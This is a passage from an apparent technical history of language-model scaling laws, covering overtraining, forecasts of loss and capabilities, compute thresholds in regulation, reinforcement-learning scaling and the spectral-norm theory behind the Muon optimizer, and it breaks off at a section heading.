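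The effect may not matter much for the models people use most. It appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or more than 2,000 per parameter, but not in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion, or about 430 per parameter. If the number of tokens per parameter determines the threshold, Llama 3 8B was trained to just below it and Qwen3-8B, at 4,500, to well above it. Springer and colleagues tested neither model, and the threshold also depends on the fine-tuning data and learning rate. A follow-up, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), studies the role of the learning rate.

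This work came from universities and aimed to make developers reconsider how long they train models. It also bears on safety, because developers such as Meta add safety training during fine-tuning, though the tests measured general ability and not safe behaviour. The choice of optimizer also matters for fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that models trained with the newer Muon optimizer had a lower loss than those trained with AdamW, but that with enough training data the AdamW models were better after fine-tuning.

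## 2020 to 2026: predicting loss and capabilities for forecasters and training teams

A company planning a large training run wants to know how good the model will be before paying for it. People who worry about dangerous AI want to know the same thing a few years further ahead. Both groups use the same formulas to extrapolate from small models to large ones. The formulas predict loss well, but both groups want to know what the model will be able to do, and it has been much harder to predict which skills come with a given loss.

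### What training teams do with the curves

Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the loss at which it would end. Its researchers had trained much smaller models by the same methods, with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

*L* = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is training compute, *b* is negative and *c* is the floor. They used no partial results from the large run. The forecast was for the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, and it proved very accurate. But it is a single published success, and companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed.

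The floor matters a great deal over such a distance. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published results and finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor get an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, as Kaplan and colleagues did. A wrong formula can easily produce that exponent. Suppose loss follows Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula, with a floor of 1.82, and a team trains two small models, one with 100 times the compute of the other, whose losses are 2.82 and 2.26. A power law without a floor that passes through both points has an exponent of 0.048, and its prediction for a third run halfway between them would be off by less than 2%. For a run with 10,000 times the compute of the larger model, it predicts a loss of 1.45, which is below the floor. The true loss would be about 1.9.

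*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how training teams use scaling curves to find faults and compare improvements, as well as to make forecasts. Its Anthropic authors included Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, the team knows to look for a fault that appears only at scale, such as rounding errors, bad data or failing hardware. The team can also use the curve to compare a new method with a larger model. If the method improves performance as much as making the model 10% larger would, the team can choose whichever is cheaper.

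A company can also use a scaling curve to decide against spending money. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models of different sizes to predict people's film ratings, without training them for the task. The typical error fell steadily from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, but the best specialised system has an error of 0.82. By extending this trend, they estimated that a language model would need about 800 trillion parameters to match that system.

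### Forecasts and legal thresholds

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on "biological anchors", the best-known forecast of advanced AI based on compute. She asked how much compute it would take to train an AI system that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her reference points ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹ for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She then estimated when somebody could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date for such a system was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The method assumes that more compute reliably produces a more capable model, and scaling laws are the main evidence for that.

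Governments later used compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ operations is enough to train a model with about 290 billion parameters. Llama 3 405B exceeds the EU threshold at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while Llama 3 70B falls below it at 6.3 × 10²⁴.

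Early versions of several developers' safety policies required new tests for dangerous abilities whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set factor, which was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better methods. It is a more refined measure than the legal thresholds, which count only training compute, but it still assumes that dangerous abilities increase in step with improvements in loss.

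### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Ganguli and colleagues thought that forecasters could predict a large model's loss but often not its abilities. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. The 2020 scaling law for model size predicts a drop in loss of only about 18% between those last two models. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, since a single day is harder to forecast than the average of a season.

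Some skills also go unnoticed until somebody tests for them. Ganguli and colleagues asked a language model with 52 billion parameters whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and it was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial tool used to assess US defendants. When the question mentioned race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The developers had not meant to give the model this ability, and the researchers said that nobody should use a language model for this purpose.

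Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, named and defined these sudden skills. An ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of cases, including Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, which seemed to show that scaling would not help. Brown and colleagues had suspected GPT-3's design and suggested building a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM then beat chance with the ordinary design at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

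In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is five tokens long, that a model gets each one right with the same probability, and that its mistakes are independent. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer then raises that probability to the fifth power:

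| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but the strict score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the jump. On 100 questions, the model in the top row would score zero about 78% of the time and seem to have no ability.

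Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they still scored whole answers but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-bench, they found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the cases other researchers had marked as emergent. They also produced similar jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

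This is convincing for arithmetic but doesn't settle the matter. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six of their tasks improved before the scores did, and pointed out that this doesn't show at what scale the scores will improve. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with four correct digits out of five, so for them the strict score is the right one, and its sudden rise matters whatever the cause.

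There is also evidence of jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two sets of exam questions. By three measures, two of them continuous, performance began to improve only when the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that transformers can solve only with a minimum number of layers, however performance is scored. The task is artificial, though, and doesn't show that any of the abilities in Wei and colleagues' list arise this way. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, again in models far smaller than those people use. In October 2026 *Agentic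 Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

For a forecaster, whether a jump is real matters less than whether it was predictable. The argument about scoring offers some hope that such jumps can be predicted. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, forecasters can measure the trend in small models and use simple arithmetic to predict a larger model's score under strict grading.

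### Predicting benchmark scores

That hope has held up only in part. Some of the same researchers later studied multiple-choice tests, which ought to be the easy case. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute, across five model families and twelve tests. On one science test, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, followed compute closely for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, and fell further when they scored each question as right or wrong.

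The wrong options make multiple-choice scores hard to predict. For example, a smaller model might give the correct answer a probability of 1% and a tempting wrong answer 0.5%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has learned something about the subject but now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster needs to know how the probability of every option changes with scale. Using a smoother score, which worked in 2023, didn't help.

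Gadre and colleagues, who included 46 tasks in their tests of overtraining, found clearer trends when they combined many tasks than when they looked at each one separately. Combined results are useful for planning a model, but less useful to a forecaster worried about one particular ability.

OpenAI had some success predicting GPT-4's programming skill. It forecast the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and assumed that the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of compute. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI had to leave out the hardest problems because pass rates too low to measure can't be extrapolated, but those are also the problems on which a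 new skill would show. OpenAI also noted that some tasks remained hard to predict. On one that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, models had been getting worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried a similar formula on mathematics problems, using open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They held out the run that used the most compute and predicted its result from runs that used less. On school-level problems, the forecasts were reliable only if the smaller runs included one with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI could forecast across a thousandfold gap in compute, perhaps because it trained its small models for the purpose and chose problems that suited the method. Schaeffer and colleagues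 used existing public models, including versions saved partway through training.

A factor of 100 in compute is enough for a training team, which can do a trial run with 1% of the real run's compute. For a forecaster, it covers only a little over three years if compute keeps growing about fourfold a year. Beyond that, a forecast of a particular score from today's largest models is largely a guess, and Cotra was trying to predict decades ahead.

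### The case against compute thresholds

The unreliability of these forecasts is central to Hooker's (2024) case against the European and American limits in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. A threshold makes sense if new dangers appear at about that scale, but she argues that nobody is good at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. None of the governments explained why it had chosen its number. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones, and she points out that Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi. Other improvements, such as letting a model work on an answer for longer, don't add to training compute.

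The comparison exaggerates the gap a little. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but it trained on far more text and so used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. A regulator ranking the two by compute would still have put them in the wrong order. Overtraining adds another distortion, because it can use two or three times as much compute without lowering the loss, which brings a model closer to the legal limit without making it more capable.

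Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes each year with the models on the market, and combine compute with other measures of risk. The best defence of thresholds is more modest than the idea she attacks. A regulator can know a run's compute before the model exists, when nobody can benchmark it. Compute may therefore be good enough as an easy way to decide which models to look at first, provided that regulators don't treat a model under the limit as safe.

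### Poor returns and reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the laws are smooth and long-lasting but show poor scaling. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, it grows as the twentieth root of compute. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as the last, an increase large enough that one would hope to notice a difference. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor but don't change the shape of the curve. Companies were impressed anyway because they had room to spend thousands of times more and because the eventual reward might be enormous.

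Ord is right about the arithmetic, but loss is a weak guide to what the money buys. GPT-3's accuracy on addition rose from 8% to 80% while its loss fell by about a fifth. Ord accepts that practical and financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures. If they do, the poor returns on loss explain why so few companies can compete, but they are not a reason to expect those companies to stop.

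In October 2025 he turned to reinforcement learning, which companies had begun to use heavily to teach models to reason at length. His evidence was two charts that OpenAI had released for o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics contest for strong school students. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to reason with raised its score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

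Those gains had required little extra compute, because reinforcement learning started out so small. If it uses 1% as much compute as the main phase of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. But in July 2025 a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main phase. At that level, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the gains requiring little extra compute were nearly over, and that progress from adding compute would slow down. He was reading slopes from charts whose compute axes had no numbers, mostly for a single contest, and his conclusion assumes that training methods stay about as efficient.

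Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, published a formula for reinforcement learning in the same month:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*).

*C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the formula gives an S-shaped curve, and Ord's straight lines would be its middle part. The researchers used the formula to predict the results of a run that took up to 100,000 GPU-hours. It is useful to a training team in much the same way as the older laws, since it shows whether a change of method raises the ceiling or only gets the model there sooner. It is less useful to a forecaster, because the ceiling depends on the particular model, method and set of tasks, and nobody knows what next year's ceiling will be.

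### What forecasters watched in 2026

Two widely followed measures track AI capabilities by date rather than by compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. By May the best models were at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR called any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, since averages are easier to predict than single tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. The index shows no sign yet of the slowdown that Ord expects, though a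 two-year trend is weak evidence about the next two years.

Outsiders can follow these trends without knowing how much compute a company used, which companies now rarely disclose. But a trend over time combines bigger budgets, better methods and reinforcement learning, so forecasters can't use it to predict what would happen if one of these factors stopped contributing. A scaling law does allow that prediction, at least for loss, and is still needed to estimate what a cap on training compute would achieve.

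### Did the forecast change the outcome?

The founders of Anthropic have said that forecasting was part of the reason for the scaling work. A forum commenter who quoted them thought this might be the most dramatic case ever of a forecast affecting the thing it forecast. The suggestion is plausible, but it conflates two kinds of forecast. A scaling law predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, and publishing the law doesn't change that loss. A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive also requires a guess at how much companies will spend. Even an accurate scaling law can make that forecast wrong by persuading companies to spend sooner.

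Ganguli and colleagues, who included members of the scaling team, wrote that many institutions had started to build large models "in response to the predictability afforded by scaling laws", which "de-risk investments". Their evidence was a timeline showing a burst of announcements about a year after GPT-3, from companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States. But the timeline fits equally well with companies copying GPT-3 because it worked.

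The growth of training compute is also weak evidence of whether the forecasts had an effect. Amodei and Hernandez found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest runs was growing more than tenfold a year, and later estimates for notable models are about fourfold a year. Growth did not speed up after the forecasts, although the two figures cover different sets of models, and it might have slowed more without the forecasts.

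Better evidence would come from the people who approved the budgets. If OpenAI's proposal for GPT-3 contained the curves, and an earlier proposal without them had asked for a much smaller model, the forecast changed the outcome inside the company. For the rest of the industry, the evidence would be someone who had refused to pay for a large model but agreed after seeing the curves, published in January 2020, and before seeing GPT-3 that May. Google's leaders could have read the published law in those months but, by Karen Hao's account, went on refusing until ChatGPT, which counts against a strong effect outside OpenAI. DeepMind is a more promising case because Geoffrey Irving had circulated his memo there in 2019, but it gave language models more resources only after GPT-3. The documents that could decide the question are in company archives.

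## 2023 to 2026: from the theory of weight updates to the Muon optimizer

The muP rules control how much each training step changes the values computed inside a network. In 2023 Greg Yang, who had developed muP, and two colleagues found a simpler way to measure this change. A year later, their result led to a new optimizer, Muon, which several developers have since used instead of AdamW to train very large models. Kimi K2, the first trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon, appeared in July 2025, less than two years after that result.

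### How much a matrix can stretch a list

A layer's table of weights is a matrix. A list of numbers can be treated as an arrow, whose length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A matrix stretches arrows in some directions more than in others. The singular value decomposition makes this explicit by writing any matrix as

*W* = *U* *S* *V*ᵀ.

The columns of *V* are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of *U* are the perpendicular output directions that the matrix turns them into. *S* holds the singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches each input direction. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, the most the matrix can stretch any arrow.

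The matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3) turns the vector (1, 1) into (5, 5), which is five times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are therefore 5 and 1, and its spectral norm is 5.

### One condition for every layer

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) proposed that the spectral norm of a layer's weights, and of every update to them, should be proportional to √(*n*_out / *n*_in), where *n*_in and *n*_out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs.

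The argument starts from muP's goal of keeping the entries of each activation vector, and the changes a training step makes to them, at a size of about 1 at any width. A vector of *n* such entries has a Euclidean length of about √*n*. The layer therefore has to turn a vector of length about √*n*_in into one of length about √*n*_out, and the update has to change the output by a similar length.

The spectral norm gives only the largest possible stretch, so the argument also needs the lists to line up with the directions that the matrix stretches most. Random starting weights stretch most lists by a factor close to the maximum, unless the layer's output is much shorter than its input. Updates line up because, when the gradient comes from a single training example, the update stretches only the direction of the input list. Larger batches mix many such updates, but the effective number of directions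 still stayed below 10 in small image classifiers of width 300.

The muP rules for a language model follow from the condition with a little arithmetic. Suppose that the starting weights have a typical size of σ and that Adam changes every weight by about η:

| Weights | Spectral norm required | Norm of starting weights | Required σ | Norm of Adam's update | Required η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | √*n* | σ√*n* | constant | η√*n* | constant |
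| Hidden | 1 | about 2σ√*n* | 1/√*n* | about η*n* | 1/*n* |
| Output | 1/√*n* | σ√*n* | 1/*n* | η√*n* | 1/*n* |

The input layer needs a larger norm because each token selects a single list of weights, so the layer's input has length 1 at any width. Squaring σ gives muP's starting variances, and the last column gives its learning rates. Yang and colleagues proved that this is the only scaling of spectral norms equivalent to muP, and that training blows up as width grows if any layer's norm exceeds this scaling.

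The condition also explains why the weights of wide networks seem hardly to change during training. In a hidden layer of width 8,192, a step changes each weight by about a ninetieth of its size. These small changes add up instead of cancelling, so the update's spectral norm is comparable to that of the whole weight matrix.

### The best update of a given size

The spectral condition limits the size of an update but doesn't determine its direction. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) showed that several optimizers each choose the update of a given size that lowers the loss most, but use different measures of size.

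For a small change *T* to the weights, the loss changes by about the sum of each entry of *T* times the matching entry of the gradient *G*. If the limit on the size of *T* applies to the sum of squared changes, the best update is the negative of the gradient, which is plain gradient descent. If it applies to the largest single change, every weight should move by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, which is what Adam does with its running averages switched off. If it applies to the spectral norm, the best update is −*UV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* come from the singular value decomposition of the gradient.

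This follows from writing *G* as *USV*ᵀ, which makes the predicted fall in the loss a sum with one term for each singular value. Each term is the singular value times the amount by which −*T* carries its input direction into the matching output direction. That amount is at most 1 when the update has a spectral norm of 1, so the fall can't exceed the sum of the singular values. Setting −*T* to *UV*ᵀ makes every amount exactly 1 and so reaches this limit.

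If the gradient has rows (3, 2) and (2, 3), the limit is 5 + 1 = 6. Here are the three kinds of update, each scaled to a spectral norm of 1 (every entry is subtracted from the weights):

| Update | Rows | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 5.2 |
| Adam without running averages | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 5.0 |
| *UV*ᵀ | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 6.0 |

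The *UV*ᵀ update sets every singular value to 1, so the weak direction gets as large a step as the strong one. It is also the closest matrix to the gradient among those whose singular values are all 1.

This is the best update only if the spectral norm is the right measure of size. Bernstein and Newhouse supported this choice for a single layer with a squared-error loss. They proved that the loss after an update is at most its linear approximation plus a penalty proportional to the square of the update's spectral norm, and that the direction −*UV*ᵀ minimises this bound. They said that extending the argument to other networks needs more advanced tools.

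Much of this theory explained existing methods. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, makes exactly the *UV*ᵀ update when its running totals are switched off, and a variant of it won one track of a 2024 competition for training algorithms. David Carlson and colleagues had used much the same update in 2015 to train small networks faster.

### Muon and the Newton–Schulz iteration

Keller Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, the momentum matrix *M*, decomposes it as *USV*ᵀ, and moves the weights by −η*UV*ᵀ.

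Decomposing every weight matrix at every step would be far too slow, so Muon approximates the answer with matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. The basic version, which Bernstein and Newhouse had recommended in an appendix, starts with *X* equal to *M* divided by its size and repeats

new *X* = 1.5 *X* − 0.5 *X* *X*ᵀ *X*.

If *X* is *USV*ᵀ, then *XX*ᵀ*X* is *US*³*V*ᵀ, because *U*ᵀ*U* and *V*ᵀ*V* are the identity matrix. The iteration therefore leaves *U* and *V* unchanged and turns each singular value *s* into 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³. With repetition, any starting value between 0 and √3 converges to 1. Bernstein and Newhouse derived the method from a textbook formula and later discovered that mathematicians had published it around 1970.

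Dividing the example matrix by its spectral norm of 5 gives *X*, with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) and singular values 1 and 0.2. The product *XX*ᵀ*X* has rows (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). After one step, the entries of the first row are 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.504 = 0.648 and 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.496 = 0.352, and the singular values are 1 and 0.296.

Jordan replaced this rule with a faster one that has an extra term and unusual coefficients:

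new *X* = 3.4445 *X* − 4.7750 *XX*ᵀ*X* + 2.0315 (*XX*ᵀ)²*X*.

He divided *M* by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which takes less computation than the spectral norm. For the example matrix, this square root is about 5.1.

| Steps | Basic rule, larger value | Basic rule, smaller value | Jordan's rule, larger value | Jordan's rule, smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
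| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Jordan's rule keeps the singular values between about 0.7 and 1.3 rather than converging to 1, and he was surprised to find that errors of this size did not harm the loss. In exchange, it multiplies very small singular values by about 3.4 per step instead of 1.5, or by nearly 500 over five steps instead of 8. This matters because the updates he inspected in transformers were dominated by a few directions. He speculated that Muon helps by enlarging rare directions that are weak in the gradient but still important for learning.

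### Norms for whole networks

A rule for updating one matrix doesn't determine how to balance updates across the different kinds of layer in a network. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024), which Bernstein co-wrote, gives each component a sensitivity, a mass and a norm that suits its role. Sensitivity measures how strongly the component's output reacts to a change in its input, and mass sets the component's share of the learning. For components that run one after another, the sensitivities multiply and the masses add. The norm of the whole network is the largest of the components' norms after scaling.

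*Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) derives the best update under this norm. If two layers have equal mass and the later one doubles any change in its input, the later layer gets half of a full step. The earlier layer gets a quarter, because the later layer will double the effect of the earlier layer's update. Within a hidden layer, the update is √(*n*_out / *n*_in) × *UV*ᵀ, which combines muP's scaling with Shampoo's direction. In the embedding table, the update instead scales each token's vector of changes to the same length.

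### Speed records

Jordan developed Muon in a public contest to train a small GPT-style model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Switching from AdamW to Muon made the record run 1.35 times faster. A model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag after 10 hours of training with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW.

He had good reason to prefer a contest to an ordinary comparison. Researchers have published many optimizers that they claimed beat AdamW, only for those optimizers to disappear, usually because the researchers had not tuned AdamW properly. In a contest, anyone who can tune AdamW well enough can replace Muon with it and claim the record. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all with Muon. This is strong evidence for Muon on small models trained briefly, which are what the contest tests. Muon was only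 one of many improvements that cut the record from 45 minutes to about 2.2.

Jordan said he didn't know whether Muon would work above 20 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, whether its calculations could be split across a large cluster, or whether it would help outside pretraining.

### Moonshot and the larger runs

In early 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested Muon at a larger scale. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Moonshot added weight decay, adjusted the size of the update for each weight matrix, and trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Training on 5.7 trillion tokens took about 10²³ operations, a third of GPT-3's compute. Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Franz Cesista, who contributed to Muon's code, gives the figure as "up to 2x", and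 it is safer to treat 2 as an upper limit. A compute-equivalent gain of 2 would be larger than the 1.6 from correcting how GPT-3 split its compute between parameters and text.

Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on 15.5 trillion tokens. This took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 30 times Moonlight's total. At this scale, the scores that attention heads use to compare tokens could grow until training became unstable, so Moonshot added a safeguard to Muon and called the result MuonClip. After each step, MuonClip checks the largest score in each head. If it exceeds 100, MuonClip shrinks the two weight tables that produce the score enough to bring it back to 100. For a score of 400, it halves both tables. Moonshot reported that the run finished without any spikes in the loss.

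Zhipu AI also used Muon for GLM-4.5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4. Their choice is good evidence that Muon works at large scale, because a failed run would have been very expensive. It is weaker evidence of how much compute they saved, because no company has published a matching AdamW run of that size.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) makes a smaller comparison but includes AdamW runs. It covers a model with 3 billion active parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, and one with 8 billion trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the ordinary batch size. As the batches grew, Muon's results kept improving and AdamW's did not, with the largest gains in coding and commonsense reasoning. Larger batches are useful because they let a team finish a run sooner by using more chips. However, one type of weight, in a part of the network that replaces some of the attention layers, trained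 better with AdamW.

Evidence is mixed on whether Muon's advantage grows with scale. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that for a model with 100 million parameters, the loss above the floor fell along a steeper line with Muon than with plain gradient descent as the amount of text increased. If the same held against AdamW, Muon's advantage would grow with the size of the run, unlike most of the improvements that Baidu tested in 2017, which lowered the line without changing its slope. But few developers train language models with plain gradient descent. Against AdamW, Li and colleagues found that Muon's advantage in loss shrank as models grew from 30 million to 600 million parameters, at 40 tokens per parameter.

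### Cost, late training and fine-tuning

Muon's five Newton–Schulz steps add at most 5 × width / batch size to the compute, or 0.5% with the dimensions of Llama 3 405B. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimizer, argues that this figure assumes no two chips repeat the same work. Meta divided each layer's weights among 1,024 chips, and the Muon code available in 2025 couldn't avoid duplicating work among them, so the optimizer would have become a bottleneck. *Gram Newton-Schulz* later introduced a mathematically equivalent routine that runs up to twice as fast. Muon may also be easier to run on mixture-of-experts models, because they store their weights as many small matrices instead of a few huge ones.

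Muon's update stays the same size however small the gradient becomes, so the weights can settle only if the learning rate falls. Late in training, the weak directions in the gradient may be mostly noise, and Muon enlarges them along with the useful ones. This is a plausible reason why larger batches help Muon, though the batch-size experiments don't establish the cause.

The most serious doubt about Muon comes from Li and colleagues, who found that AdamW overtakes it after fine-tuning once there is enough pretraining data. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, and measured how well each model learned a new task and how much worse it became at predicting ordinary text. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW pulled ahead at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 for models with 600 million. The reversal remained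 when each optimizer was tuned for the best result after fine-tuning instead of for the lowest loss.

The proposed explanation uses a ratio: the gap between a model's score for the correct next token and its average score for the wrong ones, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a spread of 2, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means that a disturbance is less likely to lift a wrong answer above the right one. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio when data was scarce, and those trained with AdamW had it when data was plentiful. The supporting proof covers a single step in a much simpler model and compares Muon with plain gradient descent rather than AdamW.

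If the trend in model size continues, AdamW would be the better choice for almost every model people use, since these are trained on far more than 10 tokens per parameter. That is a long extrapolation from 600 million parameters, and the crossover point varied with the fine-tuning data. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all fine-tune their models heavily and chose Muon anyway, but they may have compared only the loss before fine-tuning. Moonshot found that Muon matched AdamW as the optimizer for fine-tuning a public model, but that doesn't show whether a model pretrained with Muon is easier to fine-tune.

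### What came from theory and what from trial

The link between the theory and the optimizer is unusually well documented. Bernstein and Newhouse wrote that they had passed the method to Jordan through their workshop paper. Jordan credited that paper with suggesting the Newton–Schulz iteration, and said Bernstein had been posting about a closely related algorithm for months. Both the central operation, replacing *USV*ᵀ with *UV*ᵀ, and the way to compute it came from theory.

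Most of what made Muon beat AdamW came from trial and error. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues had tried a similar optimizer in 2022, but they applied momentum after the *UV*ᵀ step, and well-tuned gradient descent with momentum beat it. Jordan applied momentum first because it worked better, and he found his coefficients by numerical search. He also found that AdamW should handle both the embedding table and the output layer. The modular norm gives a reason to treat the embedding table differently, but not the output layer.

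Practice has drifted from the theory in how it scales the update. PyTorch's version of Muon offers three settings for this. Bernstein's follows the spectral condition and Jordan's is close to it, but Moonshot's matches the typical size of AdamW's changes to individual weights, so that a team can keep its old learning rate. An *n* × *n* matrix whose singular values are all 1 has entries of typical size 1/√*n*, so keeping the entries the same size as *n* grows makes the spectral norm grow as √*n*, which breaks the 2023 condition.

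Some of the theory came afterwards. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* shows that Muon with weight decay implicitly limits the spectral norm of the weights. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ and adds an update of norm η, a matrix whose norm is at most 1/λ can't grow beyond 1/λ. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* addresses the related difficulty of choosing the size of an update when the weights change size during training.

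None of these researchers gave a safety reason for the work. Yang and colleagues wanted to make muP easier to understand and apply. Bernstein and Newhouse hoped for "a next generation of fast and scalable optimizers", and Jordan wanted to train models faster and more cheaply. Carlson's version of the update had been published nine years earlier, but it used a slower approximation and no momentum, and there was no public contest to test it against a well-tuned rival.

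## 2021 to 2026: explanations of why loss follows power laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws to loss without a theory to explain them. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, some of which trace the exponents to the data and others to the network. Any explanation has to account for a model-size exponent of about 0.076 in formulas that set no floor on the loss, or about 0.35 in formulas that do.

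### The dimension of the data

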